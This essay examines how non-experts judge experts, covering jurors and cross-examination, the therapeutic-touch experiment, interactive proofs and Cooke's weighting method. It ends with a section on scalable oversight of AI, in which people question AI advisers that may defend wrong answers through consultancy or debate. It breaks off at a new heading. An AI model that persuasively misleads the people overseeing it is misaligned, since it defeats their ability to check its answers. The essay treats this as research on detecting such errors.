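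Trial lawyers rarely know much about the science in a case. Typically, an expert hired by the lawyer's side reads the opposing expert's report, explains where it is weak and suggests questions. The lawyer then asks the opposing expert these questions in front of jurors who know neither expert's field. An expert has therefore helped choose the questions, but the lawyer wants the jurors to doubt the witness whether or not the witness is right.

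### Goldman's case for listening to an argument

Goldman describes five sources of evidence from which people in the jurors' position might still learn something about rival experts. These sources overlap with Walton's questions, and some are more available in court than others.

| Source of evidence | What jurors usually get |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments for their own views and against their rivals' | A great deal, though only in answer to lawyers' questions |
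| Agreement from other experts | Mostly what the witnesses say about it |
| Appraisals by people able to judge the experts, including credentials | A list of degrees, posts and publications |
| The experts' interests and biases | Fees and past clients, if a lawyer asks |
| The experts' track records | Very little |

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, but he points out that a juror can't investigate the witnesses' past successes.

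An expert's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. A juror can see why funding matters without knowing any oncology. But in most trials both sides pay their experts.

Agreement among experts is harder to use than it looks. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. A juror who thought the claim as likely true as false should now think it twice as likely to be true as false, a probability of about 67%. If a second expert, equally good, reaches the same view independently, the odds double again to four to one, or 80%. But if the second expert simply repeats whatever the first one says, her agreement was certain either way,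 and the juror should stay at 67%. In general, where *X* and *Y* stand for the two experts' endorsements and *H* for the claim, the second expert multiplies the odds by

P(*Y* given *X* and *H*) ÷ P(*Y* given *X* and not-*H*).

This equals 1 whenever the second expert is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Goldman concludes that a novice can't just side with the majority of experts. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this conclusion is not true in general, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority. Jurors can seldom tell what the majority thinks anyway, because each party usually calls an expert who supports it. The jury may see one witness for each view even if nearly every specialist holds the same one, much as Mbeki's advisory panel made a lopsided field look evenly split.

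Goldman thinks an expert's arguments can help a novice in two ways. The first is *direct argumentative justification*, in which the juror has good reason to believe the expert's premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion, so she has good reason to believe the conclusion too. This rarely works for a novice, because so many of the premises are esoteric.

In *indirect argumentative justification*, the juror reasons from the way the experts argue:

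1. Whenever expert B offers evidence, expert A produces a rebuttal, but B never manages to rebut A's evidence.
2. The best explanation is that A knows more about the question or is better at reasoning about it.
3. The expert with more expertise is more likely to be right.
4. So A's conclusion is more likely to be right than B's.

The juror can observe the pattern in step 1 without being able to tell whether any of A's rebuttals is sound. Goldman calls A's advantage *dialectical superiority*, by which he means more than skill in debate, and he treats it as a fallible sign of expertise. He considers quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay highly for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

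Step 2 is the most doubtful part of the argument, since A may answer better simply because she has testified forty times. Step 3 is weaker in court than elsewhere because a lawyer usually finds out what experts will say before choosing one. A side with a poor case may therefore find the one excellent specialist who is wrong about the issue.

A cross-examination also differs from the debate Goldman describes. The witness faces a lawyer instead of a rival expert, and may not be free to raise points the lawyer has avoided. If she answers badly, the jurors may have learned only that the lawyer is skilled at questioning. If one expert testifies on Tuesday and the other on Friday, jurors have to remember the first expert's answers to compare the two.

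### The practised debater

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that in persistent public disputes, outperforming an opponent in debate shows only that a speaker knows the issues and argues well. Levy credits the philosopher Alexander Guerrero with the point that rebuttals that convince a layperson are not evidence of genuine expertise. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert "every single time", unless the expert is also a skilled debater. Grundmann reaches a similar conclusion. Jurors who count how many objections an expert raises and answers may score a quack as highly as anyone, but to count only good objections and correct answers, they need to be experts themselves.

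Levy extends this argument to the rest of Goldman's list. To judge how much weight agreement among scientists deserves, a novice would have to know whether they had relied on one another too much, and the right amount of reliance varies from field to field. Credentials don't settle long-running disputes, because dissenters can usually find someone with excellent credentials to support them. A climate sceptic may take money from an oil company, but mainstream scientists also depend on grants and want prestige, and a novice can't easily tell which incentive distorts more. Even a mechanic's track record is hard to judge, because a driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but this is poor evidence that she needed them.

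Levy likens novices who use Goldman's criteria to experts who make claims outside their own field, which philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*. If a virologist is unreliable about the economics of lockdowns, he argues, a person with no relevant training will hardly be more reliable about which economist to believe. In his view, people who use the criteria are extending trust they already have. A juror who believes a professor because of the professor's university is relying on trust in universities. This works well if the university deserves that trust, but if the juror trusts the wrong institutions, checking more credentials won't help.

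Goldman's defenders can reply that a weak sign is still useful. If the better expert also argued better in 60% of disputes, a juror who had no other evidence would be right 60% of the time by siding with whoever argued better. But the figure might be under 50% if the side with the weaker case spent more on finding a polished witness. Levy doesn't estimate the figure, and it probably varies a lot between kinds of case.

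Levy's argument is also strongest for disputes like those over climate change and Covid vaccines, which have lasted for years, giving organised interests time to imitate every sign of expertise. He says that people would already have used any criterion that could settle such a dispute. Jurors often face a new question about one bridge or one blood test, and nobody has had time to set up a rival institute on it. But the parties may settle before trial if the evidence is very one-sided, so easy cases are probably less common among those jurors see than among disputes in general.

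I think the most promising reply, and the one the Court's hopes depend on, is that jurors can assess part of an argument directly if they understand why one step in it fails, whichever expert they find more impressive. Levy himself notes that judging between rival answers may take less expertise than finding an answer from scratch. A lawyer with a good adviser can direct the jury's attention to a single step, and some mistakes are the same in every field.

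### One missing control group

Many experiments on jurors use a fictional harassment case in which a psychologist testifies that sexualised material affects how men treat women at work. Suppose she showed 40 men a series of sexualised advertisements, then had each of them interview a woman for a job. Twenty-four of the men (60%) asked at least one sexual question. She concludes that the advertisements made them behave this way.

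The employer's lawyer asks, "How many of the men who hadn't seen the advertisements asked a sexual question?" The psychologist replies that she didn't test any. Her study had no *control group*, meaning people treated the same way except for the thing under study.

To see why the answer matters, a juror must realise that the 60% figure is compatible with very different effects.

| If this share of men had asked such questions without seeing the advertisements | The advertisements would have |
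|---|---|
| 60% | made no difference |
| 20% | raised the share by 40 points |
| 80% | lowered the share by 20 points |

She must also notice that the psychologist has made a claim about causes, while the study would support only the claim that many of these men asked sexual questions. And she has to recognise what evidence would support the causal claim. If the psychologist answers that 60% is shockingly high, or that she has seen this behaviour throughout her career, her answer still doesn't show what the men would have done otherwise. Comparing them with a group of clergymen tested on another day wouldn't show this either, because the clergymen might differ from the 40 men in other ways. Researchers avoid this problem by assigning people to the groups at random.

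Because of the missing group, the juror can learn almost nothing from this study about the advertisements' effect. She should go back to whatever she had reason to believe before she heard about it, rather than conclude that the advertisements are harmless.

Now suppose the psychologist had randomly assigned another 40 men to watch ordinary advertisements, and only eight of them (20%) had asked a sexual question. The lawyer could still ask how many of the men had ever worked for his client, and she would have to say none. That is a fair question about whether the result applies to this workplace, but it doesn't undermine the 40-point difference between the two groups. If the questioning lowers jurors' trust in the psychologist equally in both versions, it has made them more doubtful but not more sensitive to the quality of the evidence.

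### Whether judges and lawyers spot the flaw

Cross-examination can't expose a flaw that the lawyer never asks about. Psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews the evidence in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In 2000 she and Bradley McAuliff gave judges descriptions of a study like the one above. Each judge read about either a sound study or one with no control group, a *confound* (some other difference between the groups that could explain the result), or a researcher whose expectations could have influenced the result. The quality of the study made no difference to whether the judges would admit the testimony.

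Kovera, Melissa Russano and McAuliff gave lawyers the same materials in 2002. Whether the study was sound or flawed, 95% of the lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude it. When they described how they would cross-examine the psychologist, they rarely mentioned flaws in the design, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. Attacking sound evidence may serve a lawyer's client well, but if lawyers attack every study, jurors can't learn anything about a study from the fact that a lawyer attacked it.

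Austin asked 95 lawyers to write their own questions for a psychologist who had used an intelligence test. In some versions the test was less reliable, meaning its scores were less consistent when someone took it twice or when different examiners scored it. In some, the examiner's expectations could have biased the result. The lawyers rated the less reliable test lower for scientific quality but did not write questions that would expose the problem. They did not rate the biased test lower, but some wrote questions about the bias. Perhaps they found it easier to ask whether an examiner knew what result to expect than to ask about a statistic. The lawyers apparently had no expert to coach them, so a well-prepared lawyer might do better.

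### Whether questioning helps jurors

In *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) tested whether good questions help by writing the cross-examination for the harassment case themselves. They varied the *construct validity* of the psychologist's study (how well it measured what it was supposed to measure), whether the research was generally accepted, and how closely it resembled real life. The mock jurors' ratings of the testimony's validity did not depend on the study's construct validity, and cross-examination did not make them more sensitive to it. They did respond to the information about general acceptance and realism. The testimony also made men more likely to find that the workplace was hostile, but did not affect women's verdicts.

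The researchers describe general acceptance as a *heuristic cue*, a shortcut that people use instead of examining the evidence. Goldman would count it as evidence of agreement from other experts, and Grundmann considers such agreement the best general sign that an expert is right. So the jurors had some reason to rely on it. But they missed a flaw in the study itself, and had only the word of people in court for what other scientists thought.

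Jurors seem to do better at noticing a missing control group. McAuliff's *Juror need for cognition and sensitivity to methodological flaws in expert evidence* reports two studies. In the first, 252 people reporting for jury duty in Florida read a 15-page summary of a harassment case. In a 2008 article on the same kind of case, McAuliff and Kovera reported results for jurors with a high need for cognition, the psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys hard thinking. These jurors were more likely to find for the plaintiff, and rated the psychologist's study more highly, when it had a control group. Other jurors showed no such sensitivity. Kovera's later review, however, lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognise.

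The most favourable result for cross-examination also concerns control groups. Jacqueline Austin and Kovera reported in 2015 that jurors were better at recognising the problem with a study that lacked a control group when the lawyer's questions were scientifically informed. The questions made jurors more sensitive to the flaw, not just more doubtful in general, which is roughly what the Supreme Court had hoped for.

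Austin did not get the same result with the intelligence test. Mock jurors watched a video of a civil trial in which the questioner either explained the test's flaws or showed no understanding of them. In some versions the judge asked the informed questions instead of a lawyer, which might have made them seem less partisan. Informed questions did not help jurors assess the test's reliability or validity, whether a lawyer or the judge asked them. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* describes a 2019 article by Austin, now Jacqueline Austin Chorn, and Kovera, which reached the same conclusion about judges, lawyers and jurors. The article seems to draw at least partly on the same research, so it shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation.

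These results may differ because the flaws were different. A lawyer can expose a missing control group with one question, and a juror can work out why it matters from everyday experience. But to interpret a reliability score, a juror needs to know what scores good tests usually get. The less reliable test in Austin's experiment was also only moderately unreliable, so jurors who mostly ignored the problem may not have been far wrong.

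### When a second expert testifies

The Supreme Court's other main safeguard was contrary evidence, which often means an opposing expert. In 2008 Lora Levett and Kovera gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. They varied the quality of the expert's research and whether the prosecution called its own expert. The prosecution's expert explained what was wrong with the defence expert's methods in some versions and gave more ordinary opposing testimony in others.

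Jurors who heard an opposing expert were more likely to convict, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound and whether or not the opposing expert discussed the research methods. The opposing expert had made jurors generally sceptical. Because the expert they doubted was a defence witness, this could have led them to convict a defendant whose expert was right.

Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* reports three studies of why the safeguard failed. According to Kovera's article for the Association for Psychological Science, jurors who heard an opposing expert began to question whether other scientists accepted the original expert's research, and then doubted both experts. The jurors' inference was reasonable, but the evidence was misleading because each side in a trial picks its own expert.

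An opposing expert can be more effective with a visual aid. In a 2015 study by Angela Jones and Kovera, the opposing expert used a demonstration to take jurors through the flaws in the other expert's study and show why they undermined the conclusion. This made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence. Like the successful cross-examination, it worked by helping jurors follow one part of the argument, and did not depend on their judging which expert was more impressive.

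In another experiment, 155 participants in a mock sexual assault trial heard invalid forensic testimony about a hair comparison. A defence expert who explained its limits increased the number of not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge had no effect. Because no group heard valid testimony, the experiment cannot show whether the defence expert made jurors more discerning or would have made them doubt any hair comparison.

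### How far the experiments apply to real trials

Kovera and her collaborators ran most of these experiments, several of which used versions of the same harassment case. Nearly all the evidence was psychological, and jurors may react differently to an engineer or a pathologist. They may dismiss a psychologist more easily because they have their own opinions about how people behave, or they may miss flaws in her study more often because its conclusion sounds like common sense.

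A real trial also gives jurors more time and more help. They may hear the same point from the cross-examining lawyer, from the opposing expert and in closing speeches, then discuss it with eleven other jurors, one of whom might have taken a statistics course. But a real lawyer may not ask the informed question that the researchers wrote for the experiment. Kovera notes that doctoral students in psychology often spend a whole semester on research methods, so it is not surprising that jurors don't master them during a mock trial.

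Some courts let jurors submit written questions for the judge to put to a witness. Legal scholars have proposed wider use of this practice, note-taking, and short tutorials on scientific evidence. Written questions would at least let a juror say what she hadn't understood. In the harassment case, a juror who wondered what the other men would have done could ask, even if both lawyers had overlooked the question.

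### Experts who question each other

Australian courts and tribunals have developed an alternative called *concurrent evidence*, or informally "hot-tubbing", mostly for cases that a judge decides without a jury. The experts usually meet before the hearing and write a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why. They then give evidence together. The judge takes them through the disagreements one at a time, and the experts can comment on each other's answers and question each other. The lawyers can still ask questions.

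This removes some of the problems with cross-examination. The person asking about a flaw understands it, and someone who can recognise an evasive answer responds to the witness immediately. The joint statement also shows the judge how much the experts agree on, which could correct the impression that they disagree about everything. But the parties may still have chosen experts from opposite ends of a field. A confident expert may also dominate a better but more hesitant one, so Levy's worry about practised debaters still applies.

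Evaluations have mostly recorded what participants thought. A 2005 study by Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal drew on the experience of the tribunal's own members, and Hazel Genn's 2012 interim report on a pilot in Manchester, England, drew on the views of judges, lawyers and experts. Both were broadly favourable, and participants thought the procedure made expert evidence easier to compare and could save time.

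Neither evaluation could show whether judges reached correct decisions more often, because nobody had an independent way of knowing which expert was right. A judge might find a discussion much clearer than a cross-examination and still believe the wrong person. Researchers could test this by staging the same dispute in both formats before different judges, using a sound study in some versions and a flawed one in others. They could then compare how often judges in each format distinguished the sound study from the flawed one.

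## A child's test of therapeutic touch: questions whose answers the questioner knows

Jurors struggle partly because nobody in the courtroom can tell them whether an expert's answer is correct. In 1996 Emily Rosa, a nine-year-old in Loveland, Colorado, avoided this problem by asking only questions whose answers she already knew. The experts she tested practised therapeutic touch, a treatment in which a healer passes her hands a few centimetres above the patient's body. Practitioners say that they can feel a "human energy field" there and that smoothing it out treats illness. Dolores Krieger, a nursing professor at New York University, developed the treatment in the early 1970s, and by the 1990s nurses were using it in at least 80 North American hospitals.

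The reporter Gina Kolata writes in *Therapeutic Touch Gets Roughed Up* that Emily was planning a science-fair project about coloured sweets when she noticed a videotape on therapeutic touch that her mother, a nurse, was watching. Emily said she knew a way to test the practice.

### The experiment

The practitioner sat at a table and put both hands, palms up, through openings at the bottom of a tall screen, with a towel over them to prevent peeking. Emily tossed a coin to choose one of the practitioner's hands, held her own hand 8 to 10 centimetres above it and said "Okay". The practitioner then said, with no time limit, which hand Emily's was near. Ten trials took between 7 and 19 minutes.

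Rosa, Rosa and colleagues (1998) reported the results in *A Close Look at Therapeutic Touch*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In 1996 Emily tested 15 practitioners, who were right in 70 of 150 trials. In 1997 she tested 13, including seven of the same people, in front of a television crew, and they were right in 53 of 130. Altogether, 21 practitioners gave 123 correct answers in 280 trials, or 44%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They had between one and 27 years' experience, but the more experienced ones did not do significantly better.

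The researchers decided in advance that anyone with at least eight correct answers out of ten would pass and take the test again. Ten guesses can produce 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 45 contain exactly eight right answers, ten contain nine and one contains ten, so a guesser's chance of passing is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. (Rosa and colleagues give 45/1,024, which is the chance of getting exactly eight.) A guesser would pass twice in a row only about 0.3% of the time. Across 28 sets of ten trials, guessing alone should produce one or two passes. One practitioner scored eight, then six on the retest.

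The pass mark was hard on anyone with a modest ability, as the binomial formula shows.

| Share of trials a practitioner can really get right | Chance of at least 8 out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5% |
| 67% | 30% |
| 75% | 53% |
| 90% | 93% |

One failed set of ten is therefore weak evidence against one practitioner, but the total is much stronger evidence against the group. People who could find the hand two times in three would have been right about 187 times in 280, and the practitioners were right 123 times.

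### Why she did not need to understand the practice

Emily tested healers without being one, although Socrates thought that only a doctor could test a doctor. Her mother and stepfather had collected 853 publications that at least mentioned therapeutic touch or dealt with its predecessors. An outsider judging the treatment by reading them would have faced Mbeki's problem of knowing which ones to believe. Emily found a consequence of Krieger's theory that was exoteric in Goldman's sense, since anyone can check where a hand is. She didn't have to decide whether energy fields exist or whether the theory made sense.

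The child knew each answer because she had placed her hand herself. She chose the side by tossing a coin, so practitioners could not do well by guessing her habits, such as switching sides too often to look random. The screen and towel hid the answer. Repetition mattered because a guesser has an even chance of getting any single trial right.

The design's one weakness was that Emily knew where her hand was when she said "Okay", so her voice or posture might have given its position away or misled the people she was testing. A second child who had not seen the coin could have asked for the answers instead.

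### What the practitioners objected

Several practitioners said Emily's hand left a "memory" of itself, which they could not tell from the real hand in later trials. Others said their own hands became too hot to sense anything. Rosa and colleagues replied that, if so, the first trial should have gone best, but only seven of the 15 first answers in 1996 were correct. Healers also normally work for 20 or 30 minutes at a time, which counts against the explanation about hot hands.

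Some practitioners also objected that the left hand receives energy and the right hand transmits it, so the field is harder to feel with the right. In 1996 the practitioners tested were correct in 43 of the 78 trials (55%) in which Emily chose the left hand and in 27 of the 72 (38%) in which she chose the right, but this difference reflects a tendency to say "left". They said it in 55% of the trials when her hand was over the left and in 63% when it was over the right. If the left hand really received energy, they would have said "left" more often when her hand was over it, but they said it about 7 points less often.

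Practitioners also thought they should have been allowed to feel her field before starting. In 1997 she let them feel it and choose which hand she would use. Seven chose the left and six the right, and they scored no better. Afterwards they blamed their results on the towel, dry hands and the television crew.

Krieger objected that 21 people were too few and unrepresentative. They all came from north-eastern Colorado, but the researchers had not selected weak practitioners. They found 25 and tested everyone who was willing and turned up. The 280 trials were also plenty to detect the ability that practitioners claimed.

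Cynthia Hutchison, research coordinator of Healing Touch International, went further, saying in an official response that practitioners don't need to sense the field at all. Science-Based Medicine's *Quackery is quackery, even if it seems harmless* quotes the response at length. Hutchison argued that Emily had tested the least important part of the treatment, as if someone had studied a horse by looking only at its legs, and she objected that nobody in the experiment was trying to heal anyone. She added that Emily could not be neutral, and that Emily's thoughts might have blocked her own field.

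Emily's family was not neutral. According to Time's *Emily's Little Experiment*, her mother had campaigned against therapeutic touch for nearly a decade, and her stepfather chaired a group opposed to it. He also did the statistics. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, but the coin and the screen left little room for the family's opinions to affect the score. The practitioners who felt Emily's field in 1997 and chose a hand evidently didn't find the field blocked. Anyone who still suspects that it was can repeat the test with a believer in Emily's place. A critic suggested this to Hutchison in 1998, and she replied that someone neutral was planning to repeat the study. When he wrote about the exchange in 2008, he was still waiting for that study.

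Her claim that sensing is unnecessary contradicts Krieger, who told Kolata that anyone with training can easily feel the field. But it weakens the researchers' conclusion that health professionals had no justification for using the treatment. They argued that a healer who cannot feel the field cannot adjust it. Still, a patient might feel calmer after 20 minutes of someone's attention even if the theory is false, and only a clinical trial could measure that.

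### Scores below chance, and warm hands

*Consider experimenter effect alternative medical research*, in the Duke Chronicle, pointed out that 44% is significantly below chance, and suggested that Emily had unconsciously cheated or that her scepticism had somehow influenced the results. People who were guessing would score at least this far from 50%, in either direction, between 4% and 5% of the time. Bad luck is a reasonable explanation, and a low score does not support the practitioners' claim that they could find the hand. But someone who was wrong in every trial would plainly be detecting something, so a tester should decide beforehand how to interpret very low scores. Rosa and colleagues tested only for scores above chance.

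A high score would not have proved that energy fields exist either. Schwartz, Russek and Beltran (1995), in *Interpersonal Hand-Energy Registration*, asked 61 untrained, blindfolded volunteers which of their hands an experimenter's hand was above. They were right 66% of the time. The researchers called this registering "hand-energy", a term that included ordinary warmth. Their controls were also looser than Emily's. They used a blindfold rather than a screen, and in the larger of their two experiments everyone had the trials in the same order, so a common guessing habit could have raised many scores at once. In 1999 Long and colleagues found that people could detect a nearby hand better than chance, but not when heat-blocking material lay in between. Emily's towel may also have blocked heat. Without it, practitioners might have passed by feeling warmth, and she would have needed another experiment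 to find out how.

### The two-ball test

The same method can test any claim to tell two things apart. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He shows her the balls, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She will be right every time if she can see a difference, but will have to guess if she is pretending.

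A pretender passes one round with probability 1/2 and *n* rounds with probability (1/2)ⁿ. That is 1 in 32 for five rounds, 1 in 1,024 for ten and about 1 in a million for 20. By adding rounds, the man can make the chance of being fooled as small as he likes without learning anything about colour.

In the imitation games, colour-blind people passed as people with normal colour vision because they had heard so much talk about colour. They would fail this test however well they talked. But passing it shows only that the friend can tell the balls apart. She might have spotted a scratch on one of them, just as a healer might detect a hand by its warmth.

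### Claims the questioner could never work out

The colour-blind man could also have checked the colours with a borrowed colour meter. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, published in 1985 by the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, sets out a theory that covers claims too difficult for the questioner to check directly. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who can do only a modest amount of computing but can toss coins and ask questions. An honest prover must be able to convince her of a true claim nearly every time, and any prover must have at most a tiny chance of convincing her of a false one.

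Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon produced an example that closely resembles the two balls. A prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. With 50 dots there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ rearrangements, far too many to try. So the verifier secretly picks one of the networks by tossing a coin, shuffles its dots and asks the prover which network she started from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either. The verifier knows the answer to each question she asks, although she may have no practical way to work out for herself whether the networks differ.

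In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that such methods work for every claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would outlast the universe. "Reasonable" here means that the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One such claim is that the player about to move can force a win from a given half-finished position on a huge board in the game Hex.

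The proof turns the claim into one about the total of an enormous table of numbers. A tiny table shows how the verifier catches a lie. The formula 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, gives four entries, 1, 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 11. Suppose the prover says 12.

1. The verifier asks for a straight-line formula that gives the total over *y* for any *x*. The true one is 2 + 7*x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To support the lie, the prover offers 2 + 8*x*.
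2. She picks a random *x* between 1 and 1,000, say 5. The prover's formula gives 42, and the true one gives 37. The prover now has to defend 42.
3. She asks for the formula in *y* when *x* is 5. The true one is 11 + 15*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 37. The prover needs 42, so offers 11 + 20*y*.
4. She picks a random *y*, say 3, for which the prover's formula gives 71. She puts *x* = 5 and *y* = 3 into the original formula, gets 56, and knows that the prover lied.

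Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a lie goes undetected in a round only if the verifier happens to pick the crossing point, a chance of at most 1 in 1,000. With 50 letters instead of two, the table would have about 10¹⁵ entries, but she would need only 50 rounds. She can keep the overall risk small by picking from a larger range of numbers.

The theory later inspired proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a human judge. But interactive proofs, like machine-checked mathematical proofs, apply only to claims stated exactly. Nobody knows how to turn "this drug is safe in pregnancy" into a formula that a patient could check in the last step.

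### Cooke's method

Experts on drugs and volcanoes mostly give estimates, which can be more or less wrong. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, described a way to score such experts. Besides the questions that matter, they answer perhaps 10 or 20 *seed questions* from their own field, to which the questioner knows or will soon know the answers. For example, volcanologists might estimate the gas output that an instrument recorded last month, before the figure is published.

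For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about one of every 20 true answers should fall below her low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure.

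*Calibration* measures how well the true answers fit this pattern. Cooke calculates

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and *p* is the share that should have (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

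*Informativeness* rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could score quite well by always answering "between zero and a million". The score for one question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is each interval's share of a background scale wide enough to hold every expert's answers. Cooke averages this score over the questions.

An expert's weight is her calibration multiplied by her informativeness. In this invented example, three experts answer 20 seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the informativeness scores assume ranges centred on 50.

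| Expert | Typical range | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35 to 65 | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 87% |
| Ben | 45 to 55 | 4, 6, 7, 3 | 0.026 | 1.76 | 6% |
| Carla | 20 to 80 | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 7% |

Ben sounds the most precise, but seven of the 20 true answers fell outside his ranges when only about two should have. Carla's ranges held every answer but were too wide to be much use. Cooke also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.05, Ben would get no weight, Ana would get 92% and Carla 8%. The questioner then uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities on the real questions.

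Ana may just have been lucky with these 20 questions. Researchers have tested for this kind of luck by checking whether the weights work on seed questions that weren't used to set them. Robert Clemen tried this in 2008 on a small set of past studies and found no clear advantage over giving every expert equal weight. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) used a larger set of 33 studies. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for the different ways of dividing the questions. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

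This is good evidence that the method detects something real, but Colson and Cooke judged success by Cooke's own measure, calibration multiplied by informativeness. On average, the weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. Someone who mainly fears surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Seed questions can also test the signs of expertise that Goldman hoped novices could use. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to rank one another and then gave them questions with known answers. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings predicted the scores poorly. A patient who asks several physicians to recommend a cardiologist may therefore learn mostly about reputation.

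### Where seed questions run out

This kind of test works only if the experts agree to take it. In 1996 the magician James Randi's foundation offered $742,000 to anyone who could detect an energy field under conditions like Emily's. One person tried and failed, and nobody else came forward even after the prize passed $1.1 million. Emily's mother thought practitioners had agreed to the science project because a nine-year-old did not threaten them. A non-expert also usually needs a specialist to write good seed questions, though anyone can mark the answers.

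A claim about a single event is hard to test because it supplies only one question. Barry Barish's claim that his team would overcome technical noise in LIGO was about one machine. A juror who wants to know why a bridge fell might ask the engineer to diagnose 20 earlier collapses with known causes, with the names removed. But investigators may have settled those causes because the earlier collapses were easier to explain than the one in court.

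Long-run forecasts are harder to check because the answer comes too late. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Cooke, published estimates of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels by 2100 and beyond. They weighted the judgments of 22 specialists by how well each answered seed questions. Those questions had to cover things scientists could already measure, but ice sheets may behave in unfamiliar ways in a much warmer world. The scores therefore give a town deciding how high to build its sea wall only a weak reason to trust some specialists' ranges more than others.

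Good seed questions can also differ from the question the questioner needs answered without anybody noticing. In 2015 Collins could have answered many questions about gravitational-wave detectors correctly, and a questioner who asked only those would not have found out that his account of gravity gradients was ten years out of date.

Mbeki could not set the answer to whether AZT was toxic by tossing a coin. But several trials of short drug courses for pregnant women reported their results in 1999, and he could have asked Duesberg and the South African HIV doctors to predict the infection rates beforehand. Those questions would have been very close to the one he had to decide. He could have asked only a handful of them, which would have been enough to expose someone who expected the drugs to do nothing but too few to rank the doctors.

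## People who question AI systems that know more than they do

A person who asks a language model whether a drug is safe in pregnancy can first test it on a few questions she already knows the answers to, but good answers to those are only weak evidence that it will be right about the drug. After that, she can only read its explanation and ask follow-up questions. AI researchers study how well this works because companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake, training will reward both. Researchers call the wider problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do *scalable oversight*. In their experiments, unlike in a courtroom, somebody knows the right answer and can count how often the questioner reaches it.

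### One adviser or two

In *consultancy*, a person called the judge questions a single adviser, which may be defending a wrong answer.

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, picks one and says how confident she is.
2. The researchers assign the adviser one of the answers, which is right about half the time. The adviser has to defend it to the end.
3. The adviser makes its case, the judge asks questions, and the adviser replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
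4. The judge picks an answer again and gives her new confidence.

*Debate* adds a second adviser, usually a copy of the same model, to defend the other answer. In some versions the judge can question both advisers, and in others she only reads what they write.

In consultancy, a judge questions one adviser, who is right about half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser will also be right about half the time, and one who ignores the adviser will keep her original score. She can improve only if right advisers change her mind more often than wrong ones do. Consultancy therefore tests whether people gain from questioning one adviser, and comparing it with debate tests whether they gain more when an opponent argues against that adviser.

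Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018. They assumed it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The judge needs the honest adviser to show her one faulty step that she can check, much as good cross-examination did for some mock jurors. She doesn't have to decide which adviser argues better, as she would if she relied on dialectical superiority.

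*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results on debate as mixed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. But in 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people play the advisers and let them read a text that the judges could not see, and the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as advisers, again with a hidden text, and debate helped both human judges and weaker models. In both experiments with a hidden text, the advisers could quote from it. A genuine quotation gives the judge some evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either adviser. A patient questioning a doctor rarely has such evidence.

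### Disputed claims about Covid

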